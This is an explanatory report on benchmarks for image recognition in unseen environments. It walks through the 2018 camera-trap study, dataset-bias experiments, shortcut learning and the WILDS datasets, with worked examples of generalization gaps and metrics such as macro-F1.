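# Benchmarks for recognition in unseen environments: from camera traps to language and professional work

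## What it means for a model to meet an unseen environment

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "coyote", to a photograph. To build one, developers collect photographs that people have labelled, and a machine learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its labels mostly agree with the human ones. The developers then test the classifier on photographs they held back from training. These usually come from the same cameras, places and photographers as the training photographs, but the finished classifier will have to work somewhere else.

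Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained classifiers on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and found about twice as many errors at camera locations that had supplied no training pictures as at those that had. Researchers have since built many benchmarks (shared datasets with fixed rules for testing) to measure such drops in accuracy. A tumour detector used in a new hospital or a language model given an unfamiliar kind of document could lose accuracy in the same way.

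### Distributions, environments and the gap

In this example, the input $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is its correct label. The joint distribution $P(x, y)$ gives the probability of each pairing of photograph and label in a given source of data. If the source contains many photographs of dairy farms, pictures of meadows with the label "cow" have high probability. Training examples are drawn from the training distribution and test examples from the test distribution. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift.

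A classifier $f$ turns $x$ into a predicted label, and a loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each prediction, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Developers want a low expected loss over the whole distribution. They cannot compute it, because they have only $n$ examples, so they minimise the average loss on those:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training examples. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), which *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) credits to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik. The justification is that, with enough independent draws from one distribution, the average loss comes close to the expected loss on that distribution. This argument doesn't hold when the test examples come from a different distribution.

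An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own statistical properties, such as a camera location, a hospital, or a kind of text. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, gives each domain $d$ its own distribution $P_d$ and treats the training data as a mixture $\sum_d q_d P_d$, where $q_d$ is the share that comes from domain $d$. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) ignores which domain an example came from, as does shuffling data before splitting it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose makers shuffled it so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes of writers. The shuffling discards information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

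In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the training environments. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from other environments. The generalization gap is the difference between the two, and its apparent size depends on the unit used to report it. A classifier that goes from 90% ID to 80% OOD loses 10 percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate increases by 100%, from 10% to 20%.

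### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Arjovsky and colleagues imagine training a network to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network fails on cows at the beach because it has minimised its training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

Suppose half the training pictures show cows and half show camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and the rest on sand, and 95% of the camels on sand and the rest on grass. A rule based only on the background is right 95% of the time. A rule based only on the animal's shape is right 85% of the time, because some animals are far away or half hidden. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), selects the background rule because its error on the training pictures is 5% rather than 15%.

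Combining the two cues does not help. If the shape rule errs equally often on either background, a picture of a cow has grass and a camel-like outline with probability 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425, and a picture of a camel has both with probability 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425. So 77% of pictures with this combination show cows. The combined rule with the lowest error therefore follows the background whenever the cues conflict, which makes it the same as the background rule.

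In a new place where only 10% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the background rule scores 10%, which is 85 points lower than in the original collection, while the shape rule still scores 85%. Of the pictures with grass and a camel-like outline, 98% now show camels. A test on held-back pictures from the original collection would have ranked the two rules in the wrong order for the new place.

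The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training environments but may weaken or reverse elsewhere. Even a strong link, such as 95%, can be spurious. The sign, if there is one, is that the link's strength varies between environments. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version, cows stand on green in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's. Pooling the two sets hides this difference and leaves one strong correlation.

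A shortcut is a decision rule that exploits a spurious correlation in the data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, and gives the example of a simple network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned position, and it did no better than guessing once position no longer predicted category. Testing it on images similar to the training set could not have shown which rule it had learned, because all three rules pass such a test. The training data also contained nothing to indicate that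 shape was the intended rule.

The paper by Beery and colleagues opens with three photographs of cows that they put through a commercial tagging service. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for an Alpine pasture, but left "cow" out of its top five labels for two seaside scenes. The photographs illustrate the worry but don't measure it. Some later papers report the cows and camels as an experiment that somebody ran. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, wrongly credits Beery and colleagues with training a network on the two animals.

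### Three ways for a distribution to change

Any joint distribution factors in two ways. $P(y|x)P(x)$ multiplies how common each photograph is by how probable each label is for that photograph. $P(x|y)P(y)$ multiplies how common each species is by what photographs of that species look like. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use these factors to separate three kinds of shift:

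- Covariate shift: $P(x)$ changes and $P(y|x)$ stays. A developer trains on daytime pictures of foxes and badgers and tests on night pictures. A picture that shows a fox still deserves the label "fox".
- Label shift, which they call prior probability shift: $P(y)$ changes and $P(x|y)$ stays. Deer make up half of the training pictures and a tenth of the test pictures, but each deer looks as deer did before.
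- Concept shift: the relation between picture and label changes. Two survey teams receive the same photograph of a jackrabbit, and one files it under "rabbit", the other under "hare".

The terms in the list do not have fully settled definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found contradictory definitions of covariate shift and proposed reserving the term for problems in which the input causes the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) drops the causal condition and requires only that the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. This report uses that definition.

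The type of shift also depends on what $x$ includes. In the cow example, if $x$ is only the two cues, background and outline, then $P(y|x)$ changes, because the same pair of cues means a 77% chance of a cow in one environment and a 98% chance of a camel in the other. If $x$ is the full photograph, and a careful person can always identify the species from it, then $P(y|x)$ stays the same and the shift is a covariate shift. A model that has learned to use only part of the photograph can therefore face a harder problem than one that uses all of it.

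Real environments also tend to change several factors together. Beery and colleagues note that each camera location has its own plants and animals, species frequencies, weather, camera type and camera angle. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in which both factors change, reasoning that these were rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Such shifts don't seem rarer for wildlife cameras, at least, because a new location will usually change both what the pictures look like and which species appear in them.

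### Neighbouring problems

In domain generalization, a developer has labelled data from several environments and wants a model that performs well in a new one, from which no data are available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every method must therefore assume something stays the same across environments, and methods differ in what they assume. Domain adaptation is an easier problem because data from the new environment, typically unlabelled, are available during training. Beery and colleagues called their task domain adaptation, but it would now be called domain generalization because their classifiers trained on no pictures from the test locations.

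Despite the shared name, OOD detection has a different goal, which is to flag unfamiliar inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes many detection tasks as concerning new classes, for which the model should make no prediction, whereas tests of generalization keep the classes fixed and change how the inputs look. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each: a vision system that meets a bicycle when it has no such category, and the same system at night, when the categories are familiar but performance may well drop. Benchmarks for unseen environments mostly test the second situation.

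In a subpopulation shift, every test group occurs in the training data but in different proportions. Koh and colleagues usually judge models under this shift by their accuracy on the worst group, because an average can hide poor results on some groups. In their example of land-use recognition from satellite images, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

By this definition, the cow example is a subpopulation shift, because cows on sand do appear in training, though rarely. *Change is Hard* (2023) likewise counts spurious correlations as one of its four basic types of subpopulation shift. Another type covers attributes that are missing from training altogether, as snow would be in the cow example. A new camera location is closer to this type, because no training picture shows its background.

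### Name That Dataset

The worry predates the deep networks that now dominate image recognition. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) begins with a game in which players match images to the twelve well-known collections they came from. Most people in Torralba and Efros's labs got more than 75% right, even though most of the collections were meant to be as varied as possible. The players did, however, see three images from each collection, chosen as the most distinctive.

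To test more strictly whether images can be matched to the collection they came from, Torralba and Efros trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier of the time, on 1,000 random images from each collection and tested it on 300 others from each. The best version named the right collection 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy kept rising as they added training images. Some of this only reflects subject matter, such as city streets in one collection and countryside in another. So they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections, and the classifier still scored 61%, against 20% for guessing. The car pictures also differed between collections, with more side views in Caltech-101 and more racing cars in ImageNet.

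Networks can still identify which dataset an image came from when the collections are much larger. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern network on a million images from each of three web-scale datasets, and it identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When they instead drew several "datasets" at random from a single one, the task quickly became intractable, so the network was detecting real differences between collections. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) found that networks can almost always still identify the source after each image has been reduced to object boxes or contours. But *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports that cues from image resolution alone can give strong results, and resolution may have very little to do with whether a model can recognise a cow. A high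 score therefore shows that collections differ, but not whether the difference harms recognition.

Torralba and Efros tested this more directly. They took six collections that all contained cars and people, trained a classifier on each, and tested every classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that do not. For cars, the average was 53.4 when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5 when they did not, a relative drop of 48%. The score for Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 to 26.7, while the score for PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. When the task was to locate cars within a picture, the average fell from 72.4 to 44.8, which is a drop of 38%, although the paper prints 48%. The classifiers are long obsolete, so the absolute scores are only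 of historical interest, but the design of the test is still in use.

Torralba and Efros suspected several causes. Collectors choose certain kinds of scene, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, and labellers disagree about where a category ends. The choice of pictures without the object also matters. When they drew the "not a car" examples in the locating task from all six collections instead of one, scores on three of the collections fell by 16% to 20%. They did not put all the blame on the algorithms, because no reasonable method would conclude from a training set in which every "car" is a racing car seen from behind that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

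Their results also depend on how hard each test collection is, a problem that affects every comparison of this type. The classifier that learned "person" from ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet but averaged 33.9 on the other five collections, because some of them were much easier. A harder test collection can likewise inflate a drop. The car classifier trained on MSRC, a small collection by researchers, scored 68.4 on MSRC and 9.3 on SUN09, a collection of whole scenes, a loss of 59.1 points. Yet a classifier trained on SUN09 itself scored only 28.2 there. So about 40 of the 59 points reflect SUN09's greater difficulty, and about 19 come from having trained on a different collection. Those 19 points combine the effects of scenery, framing, labelling rules and the choice of negative examples, so they don't isolate the effect of the new environment.

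## The camera-trap experiment of 2018: familiar and new locations compared

The gaps that Torralba and Efros measured mixed the effect of a new environment with differences in framing, labelling and difficulty. Beery and colleagues wanted image collections that differed in location and as little else as possible, and camera traps came close to providing them. Biologists leave these cameras at one spot outdoors, where they take pictures whenever a sensor registers heat or movement. Nobody picks the moment or composes the shot, so photographers' habits cannot make the collections differ. The camera stays still, so the background changes little between pictures, and the light varies regularly with the hour and the weather.

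New locations also mattered for a practical reason. Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues report in *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* that the biologists they worked with label about three pictures a minute and spend close to 500 hours on each project. Up to 70% of the pictures from a location show no animal, because wind in the trees, a passing car or a hiker set off the sensor. A classifier that biologists trained once would save most of this labour only if it also worked on pictures from cameras they installed later. Earlier camera-trap studies had tested classifiers on pictures from the same locations used for training.

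### The CCT-20 data and the split

The US Geological Survey and the National Park Service supplied the images. The full collection, Caltech Camera Traps, has 243,187 images from 140 locations. Beery and colleagues drew 20 locations at random from the American Southwest. They used one region to keep the animals and plants similar, so that the task would be to recognise familiar species against a new background. The paper gives 57,868 images for the resulting dataset, CCT-20. Caltech's dataset page gives 57,864, which is also the total of the parts listed below.

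Each image has one of 15 class labels or the label "empty". The classes include single species, such as coyote, and groups, such as bird or rodent. One of the 15 "animal classes" is "car", according to the class list in Beery's doctoral thesis, *Where the Wild Things Are* (2023), which reprints the experiment. One camera trigger produces a sequence of up to five frames, about a second apart. Biologists assigned the labels, often by looking through a sequence to identify a blurred or half-hidden animal. Online workers then drew boxes around the animals, which let the researchers test finding an animal separately from naming it.

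Beery and colleagues call a location that supplied training pictures a cis-location and any other a trans-location. They divided the images as follows:

- Training: 13,553 images from ten locations, all from even-numbered days.
- Cis test: 15,827 images from the same ten locations, all from odd-numbered days.
- Trans test: 23,275 images from nine other locations.
- Validation, which serves to decide when to stop training: 3,484 images from the training locations and 1,725 from one further location.

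The 2018 experiment assigned alternate days to training and testing because an earlier attempt to split the pictures at a single date had introduced a second shift, as vegetation and animals changed with the seasons. Alternating days evens out these changes, so the comparison separates the effect of place from that of time. It also makes the cis score, which covers familiar locations, optimistic, because every test picture was taken within about a day of the period covered by training, while an ecologist trains on last year's pictures and needs labels for next year's. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) followed 546 camera traps over time and found that both the backgrounds and the species at a fixed location change markedly between intervals of about a month. Plain fine-tuning of a recent model on a camera's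 past pictures often made it perform worse on the next batch than it did without fine-tuning.

### About twice the errors

The classifier was Inception-v3, a standard image network at the time, pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers kept two versions from each training run, one that did best on the cis validation images and one that did best on the trans validation images, and used each for the matching test. The two errors in a row of the table below may therefore come from different versions of the classifier.

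The table gives top-1 error, the share of cases in which the highest-scoring label is wrong. The researchers scored sequences in two ways. The "most confident" rule labels the whole sequence using the frame with the most confident prediction. The "oracle" rule counts a sequence as correct if the classifier gets any frame right, which is generous because nobody using the classifier in the field would know which frame was right. All rows exclude empty images.

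| Input | Cis error | Trans error | Gap in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images, single frames | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Full images, most confident | 17.70% | 34.53% | 16.8 | 95% |
| Full images, oracle | 14.92% | 28.69% | 13.8 | 92% |
| Cropped animals, single frames | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 140% |
| Cropped animals, most confident | 7.06% | 15.77% | 8.7 | 123% |
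| Cropped animals, oracle | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.5 | 118% |

With empty images included, the error on full images was 20.83% at familiar locations and 41.08% at new ones, nearly the same as without them. So having to decide whether an image contained an animal does not explain the gap.

Cropping nearly halved the gap in error between familiar and new locations, from 22.0 to 11.4 points, but the relative increase in error grew from 115% to 140%, because cropping removed 57% of the errors at cis-locations and only 52% at trans-locations. The points matter more to a biologist who corrects the labels by hand, since cropping saves about 215 corrections per 1,000 pictures from new cameras. Still, the result does not justify concluding that cropping removed the dependence on place, since it helped at least as much, proportionally, at familiar locations. People also drew the boxes used for cropping,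 so the error rates for cropped images assume a perfect way of finding the animal first.

The paper's text misstates the increase in error "in the best case scenario", which it describes as cropped animals with the generous use of sequences. The text gives 92%, but the paper's table gives 118% for that case and 92% for full images under the same rule. The table is right, since going from 5.52% to 12.06% is an increase of 118%. Beery's thesis repeats the incorrect sentence unchanged.

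The 2018 error rates are out of date, but accuracy still depends on location. For each of 546 cameras, Jeon and colleagues gave BioCLIP 2, a recent model pretrained on biological images, a list of the species to expect but no training pictures from that camera. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

### Finding an animal and naming it

The researchers also trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the human-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two covered. The score is mean average precision (mAP), again out of 100. On single frames, two versions of the detector scored about 77 at cis-locations and 71 at trans-locations. This is a relative increase in error of about 30%, far less than for classification. When the most confident detection in a sequence was used to score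 the whole sequence, the two versions scored 84.8 and 86.2 at cis-locations and 84.1 and 85.4 at trans-locations, a gap of less than one point for each.

Under the oracle rule, one detector scored 94.95 at cis-locations and 92.13 at trans-locations. Because the error at cis-locations was so low, this 2.8-point gap means 56% more error at trans-locations. It is therefore fair to call the gap "nearly gone" under the most confident rule, but under the oracle rule that description fits only if the gap is measured in points.

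Detection is easier to transfer to a new location than classification because the detectors had only one class, "animal". In one sequence from a new location, the classifier labelled a bobcat "cat" with an average confidence of 0.82. A detector that drew a box around the same bobcat would have been marked correct. Camera-trap systems now commonly detect the animal first and then classify the cropped image. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which describes a system for real-time wildlife alerts, treats detection as broadly transferable and classification as specific to a region, but still lists new locations as a persistent difficulty.

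### Would more data have closed the gap?

Beery and colleagues estimated that a classifier needs 20 times as many training examples to do as well at trans-locations as at cis-locations. They plotted the error for each class against the number of training pictures of that class and drew best-fit lines. (Error here is one minus the area under a precision-recall curve, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table.) For cropped animals, the cis line reaches an error of 5.33% at 500 examples, and the trans line reaches it at 10,000.

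The lines fit poorly, with an average $r^2$ of 0.261, so the number of examples accounts for about a quarter of the variation in error between classes. The points also represent different species, and a species with thousands of pictures may be inherently easier to recognise than one with forty. The factor of 20 is therefore best treated as a very rough estimate.

As a control, the researchers trained on a quarter, half and all of the images from each location, and accuracy on cropped animals at trans-locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Quadrupling the data therefore added 2.8 points, nearly all of it from the first doubling, which gives little reason to collect 20 times more pictures from the same cameras. Even this small gain is uncertain, because the main table implies a trans accuracy of 80.4% for what appears to be the same set-up as the 83.4%. The paper does not explain this difference,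 which is as large as the gain.

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a simplified linear model that suggests why more pictures per camera might help so little. Suppose that two of ten training cameras overlook a leaning fence post, and that both happen to stand where coyotes are common. Fence posts then predict coyotes in these ten places, though not across all the places where a camera might stand. Another 10,000 pictures from the same cameras would only confirm this coincidental link, but more cameras would break it. In the linear model, ordinary training does badly in new environments when there are fewer training environments than dimensions along which environments vary.

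In a second control, Beery and colleagues trained on one, two, three, five and ten locations and found that performance at new (trans) locations was stable beyond two. This does not necessarily count against the account above, because scenery can vary in far more than ten ways, and ten cameras may be as inadequate as three. Beery and colleagues deliberately studied the case of few locations and expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten. The later iWildCam benchmark, in the version Gao and colleagues used, has 243 training cameras.

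The choice of validation location made little difference either: two alternatives gave similar test results.

The researchers also tried adversarial adaptation, a training method designed for such shifts. A network learns to identify the animal while a second component is trained to predict, from the network's internal features, which domain the picture came from. Training favours features that help identify the animal but don't reveal the domain, in the hope that they will describe the animal rather than the place. The researchers extended one such method to many locations and saw no improvement over ordinary training, though they give no figures. Stefan Schneider, who won the 2018 iWildCam competition, also tried to remove associations with location from his model, for the simpler task of telling whether a picture contained an animal, but this did not help overall. Two failed attempts are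 weak evidence against such methods in general, and researchers later ran much larger comparisons on TerraIncognita, a version of the data with four locations.

### Four conditions for a clean test

The experiment met four conditions, at least approximately, that comparisons between web collections usually fail:

1. The environments are identifiable. Every picture has a location number, so nobody has to guess where one environment ends and another begins.
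2. The labels mean the same everywhere. A coyote at one camera is a coyote at all the others.
3. The class mix is similar overall. Taken together, the new locations have roughly the same proportions of each class as the familiar ones.
4. The test environments are certainly absent from training.

The easiest thing to confirm is that the training data did not include the test locations. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, whose makers gathered photographs from the web, while the test pictures came from the cameras of two government agencies. This is much harder to check for a recent model trained on web-scale data, partly because CCT-20 is itself now on the web.

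The labels are good but not perfect. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset*, which draws on the same agencies, estimates up to 5% annotation error because annotators had different styles and some pictures were hard to read. If CCT-20 has a similar rate, wrong labels could account for much of the 8.14% cis error on cropped animals. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, they add about as many errors at familiar locations as at new ones, which makes the relative increase in error at new locations look smaller. Broad classes are a subtler problem, because the birds that visit one camera may look quite different from those that visit another, though all are labeled "bird".

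The class mix deserves the most suspicion. Beery and colleagues plotted the number of test pictures of each class at cis-locations against the number at trans-locations, and concluded that the distributions were similar and probably did not account for the loss. However, the plot's axes run from 1 to 10,000 in tenfold steps, so it is hard to see when a species is twice as common at one type of location.

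Comparing results for one species at a time is a stricter check, because the proportions of species in the test pictures then cannot matter. Beery's thesis contains the numbers for deer, which had only 44 training examples in a later study with the same cameras. Inception-v3 got 50.0% of the deer wrong at familiar locations and 81.7% at new ones. The error rates of two other networks rose from 47.9% to 88.6% and from 29.3% to 77.7%. The lower accuracy at new locations is therefore not just due to a larger share of difficult species there.

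Class mix could affect the comparison even if the familiar and new locations matched overall, because individual locations had very different mixes. For example, if one training camera photographs nine rabbits for every coyote and another photographs nine coyotes for every rabbit, a classifier that uses only the background can answer "rabbit" for the first camera and "coyote" for the second, and be right on 90% of new pictures from those cameras. On two new cameras with the same pair of mixes, it has not learned which background goes with which animal, so its accuracy falls to about 50%, even though the overall mix is still half rabbits and half coyotes.

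Part of the cis score on CCT-20 may come from models learning which animals to expect at each camera. The dataset's makers describe the mix of animals at each location as "different and peculiar", and Caltech's page lists these local expectations among the difficulties of the data. The third condition therefore holds between the two groups of locations but not between individual locations.

### Are backgrounds the cause?

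One would expect this drop if the classifiers relied on backgrounds, as in the example of the cows and camels. Training on whole images does nothing to prevent this because the labels don't indicate which part of a picture matters, as *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) points out.

A new location, though, also means a different camera and camera position, as well as different scenery. Of three example locations in the paper, two have infrared cameras and one has a white flash. Individual animals may also affect the comparison. Because the training and cis-test pictures come from alternating days, the same raccoon could easily appear in both, but it is less likely to appear at a trans-location.

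Cropping does not settle the question, because it both removes most of the background and makes the animal larger in the input, since the network resizes every image to 299 by 299 pixels. The larger view helps at familiar and new locations alike, which is presumably why the cis error fell too.

Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, used the same data to train three newer networks on full images, on crops, and on crops from which a segmentation tool had removed the remaining background. Averaged over the three networks, the gap between familiar and new locations was 28.7 points on full images, 13.3 on crops and 13.8 on crops without background. In contrast to the 2018 result, cropping also reduced the relative increase in error for every network. Removing the remaining background did not narrow the average gap further, which suggests that the background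 explains only part of it. However, the segmentation tool did poorly on infrared pictures and small animals, so it may have damaged the images of the animals it was supposed to isolate. The comparison also used the validation pictures, so "new" here means a single location.

A better experiment changes the background but not the animal. Gao and colleagues did this during training on the iWildCam benchmark by cutting out animals and pasting them onto backgrounds from other training cameras. This raised the best score at unseen cameras from 33.3% to 36.5%, which is good evidence that backgrounds cause part of the problem, though a gain of 3.2 points leaves most of it unsolved.

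They pasted each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed its species, because the background can help identify the animal. An African elephant is very unlikely to be walking through a Guatemalan forest, and when an animal is blurred or half hidden, the habitat may be the best clue to its species. A classifier should use the habitat but ignore details particular to one camera's location, such as a fence post.

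The 2018 experiment also didn't include a classifier trained on the nine trans-locations and tested there on other days, so we can't tell how hard those pictures are when the location is familiar. In Torralba and Efros's data, a harder test collection accounted for most of one large drop in performance. A large difference in difficulty is less likely in CCT-20, because the locations were selected at random and detection scores were almost equal at the two types of location when image sequences were used. But detection scores are weak evidence of how hard the species are to tell apart, and the 23,275 trans test images come from only nine locations, so a different nine might have given a noticeably different gap.

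## How benchmarks create a shift, and what each design can show

The 2018 experiment did not show how much of the drop came from unfamiliar surroundings and how much from harder pictures. Many later benchmarks have the same weakness, because what a generalization gap means depends on which score it is measured against.

Koh and colleagues illustrate this reference problem with one of the ten WILDS datasets, in which a model has to find wheat heads in overhead photographs. The training fields are in Europe and the test fields are in North America. Farmers grow wheat more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are harder to find. A model could therefore do badly on the test fields even if it had trained only on photographs of those fields.

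Let $A_{a \to b}$ be the accuracy of a model trained in environments $a$ and tested in environments $b$. The usual gap then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{old} \to \text{old}} - A_{\text{old} \to \text{new}} = (A_{\text{old} \to \text{old}} - A_{\text{new} \to \text{new}}) + (A_{\text{new} \to \text{new}} - A_{\text{old} \to \text{new}})$$

The first bracket measures the difference in difficulty between the two environments, since each of its models is tested in the environment where it was trained. The second measures the performance lost by training elsewhere, which a test of unseen environments is supposed to measure. When Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on MSRC and tested it on SUN09, the first was about twice the second.

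Sometimes the second bracket is close to zero. Koh and colleagues examined the task of predicting whether a pedestrian had a weapon, using records of people New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying one. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations, as it might under a distribution shift, but training models specifically on the worst-performing groups and locations did not reduce the differences. A shortage of training examples could not be the reason, because the groups with the worst results, Black and Hispanic pedestrians, made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suspect that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

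### Real environments: WILDS

WILDS sorts data by environments that already existed, including cameras, hospitals, countries and code repositories, and sets some of them aside for testing. Each dataset needed a split that resembled a real use, training data from several environments so that a method had something to learn from, and a large drop in the performance of standard models under the shift.

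Because WILDS includes only datasets with a substantial drop in performance, it provides little evidence of how often new environments cause one. Koh and colleagues also looked at object recognition for self-driving cars in new places and at several ways of splitting Amazon and Yelp reviews, but left these out because the drops were small or absent. Treating the ten published gaps as typical of real shifts would therefore overestimate how much performance usually drops.

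The ideal way to deal with the reference problem is to train a second model only on the test environments. That takes as much labelled data from the test environments as from the training environments, and none of the ten datasets had enough. For four of them, Koh and colleagues used a compromise they call the mixed-to-test comparison. They replaced part of the training data with data from the test environments, kept the total about the same, and tested on the same kind of pictures as before.

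In FMoW-wilds, a model classifies the use of the building or land in a satellite image into one of 62 categories. The official training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. The score is the lowest accuracy among five world regions, averaged over three training runs.

| Training images | Worst region, earlier test images | Worst region, later test images |
|---|---|---|
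| Earlier years only | 58.3% | 32.3% |
| Half earlier, half later years | 56.9% | 48.6% |

The gap along the top row is 26.0 points, or 62% more errors. The gap down the last column, where the test images are the same, is 16.3 points, or 32% more errors. The other 9.7 points come from the choice of reference. The 16.3-point gap may be a slight underestimate, because the mixed model had to learn both periods from the same total number of images, and a model trained only on the later period might have scored above 48.6%.

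The 26-point figure also compares different regions. On the earlier images, the lowest scores came from Europe and Asia, and Africa was one of the easier regions at 69.1%. On the later images, Africa had the lowest score, 32.3%, while the other four regions scored between 55% and 59%. Africa's score fell by 36.8 points. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa's different mix of categories, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities, is partly responsible. That mix alone would not explain why the same model did well on earlier African images.

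### iWildCam and the choice of metric

iWildCam2020-wilds continues the camera-trap work with 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras in several countries. It has 182 classes, which Koh and colleagues describe as species, although one of them is "empty" and covers about a third of the pictures. They assigned cameras at random, 243 to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. A further 8,154 test pictures come from the training cameras, on days that supplied no training pictures, and these give the in-distribution score.

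The main metric is macro-F1, because the rare species are often the ones that ecologists most need to monitor. For a single species, precision is the share of the model's "ocelot" labels that are right, and recall is the share of the ocelot pictures that it finds. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

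Here $TP$ counts correct "ocelot" labels, $FP$ counts other pictures labelled "ocelot", and $FN$ counts ocelot pictures the model missed. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all species, so a species with five pictures counts as much as one with five thousand.

The invented example below has 100 test pictures. Model A answers "deer" every time. Model B finds most of the rare animals but labels one fox and one ocelot "deer". It also mistakes five deer for foxes and five for ocelots.

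| Species | Pictures | A: correct | A: F1 | B: correct | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 90 | 90 | 94.7 | 80 | 93.0 |
| Fox | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 57.1 |
| Ocelot | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 57.1 |
| **Accuracy** | | | **90%** | | **88%** |
| **Macro-F1** | | | **31.6** | | **69.1** |

Model A's accuracy is two points higher than model B's, but its macro-F1 is more than 37 points lower. Ordinary training tends to produce models like A, because common species dominate the average loss.

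Macro-F1 is less stable than accuracy when species are rare. If B had labelled one more ocelot "deer", its accuracy would have fallen by one point and its macro-F1 by 3.8.

The two metrics can also rank methods differently on the real data. Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the environment with the highest loss, reached 72.7% accuracy at new cameras, against 71.6% for ordinary training, but its macro-F1 was 23.9, against 31.0. Only the difference in macro-F1 is larger than the variation between training runs.

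For ordinary training, the official result is a macro-F1 of 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones. WILDS also reports accuracy, and both metrics for the validation cameras:

| Metric and set of pictures | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, test | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Macro-F1, validation | 48.8 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| Accuracy, test | 75.7% | 71.6% | 4.1 |
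| Accuracy, validation | 82.5% | 62.7% | 19.8 |

Measured by accuracy, errors rise by 113% at the new validation cameras, almost exactly matching the 2018 finding, but by only 17% at the new test cameras. Both groups came from the same random draw, and the developers used the validation cameras to pick the model, which should have raised the validation score if anything. Koh and colleagues attribute part of the difference to empty pictures, which happened to be less common at the validation cameras. The worry that nine test locations were too few in 2018 therefore seems justified, since results can differ this much even between groups of 32 and 48 cameras.

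These figures lack the control that FMoW has. Koh and colleagues did not train on the test cameras because they reasoned that randomly assigning so many cameras should make the two groups equally difficult. They expect the gap in macro-F1 to be large enough to remain in a proper comparison, but they note that cameras vary a lot and leave the measurement to others.

iWildCam meets most of the four conditions that made the 2018 test clean. Its cameras have identity numbers, and the test cameras contributed no training pictures. The labels are somewhat noisy because some ecologists label a whole burst of frames with one species even after the animal has left, but this happens at both familiar and new cameras. The weak point is that the class mix differs between familiar and new cameras, and macro-F1 only partly corrects for this. The number of false "ocelot" labels still depends on how many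 other animals there are to confuse with ocelots, and some rare species occur in one group of cameras and not in another.

The gaps for the ten WILDS datasets shouldn't be ranked against each other, because they don't all compare the same things. For the code-completion dataset Py150, as for iWildCam, the gap is the difference in performance between familiar and new environments. For the online comments in CivilComments and the product reviews in Amazon, it is the difference between average performance and performance on the worst-served groups or users, which measures inequality more than unfamiliarity.

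### Styles and collections as environments

Research on training methods relies on an older group of datasets in which an environment is a visual style or an existing image collection:

- VLCS has photographs of five classes from four collections: PASCAL VOC, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09.
- PACS has seven classes, such as horse and guitar, as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
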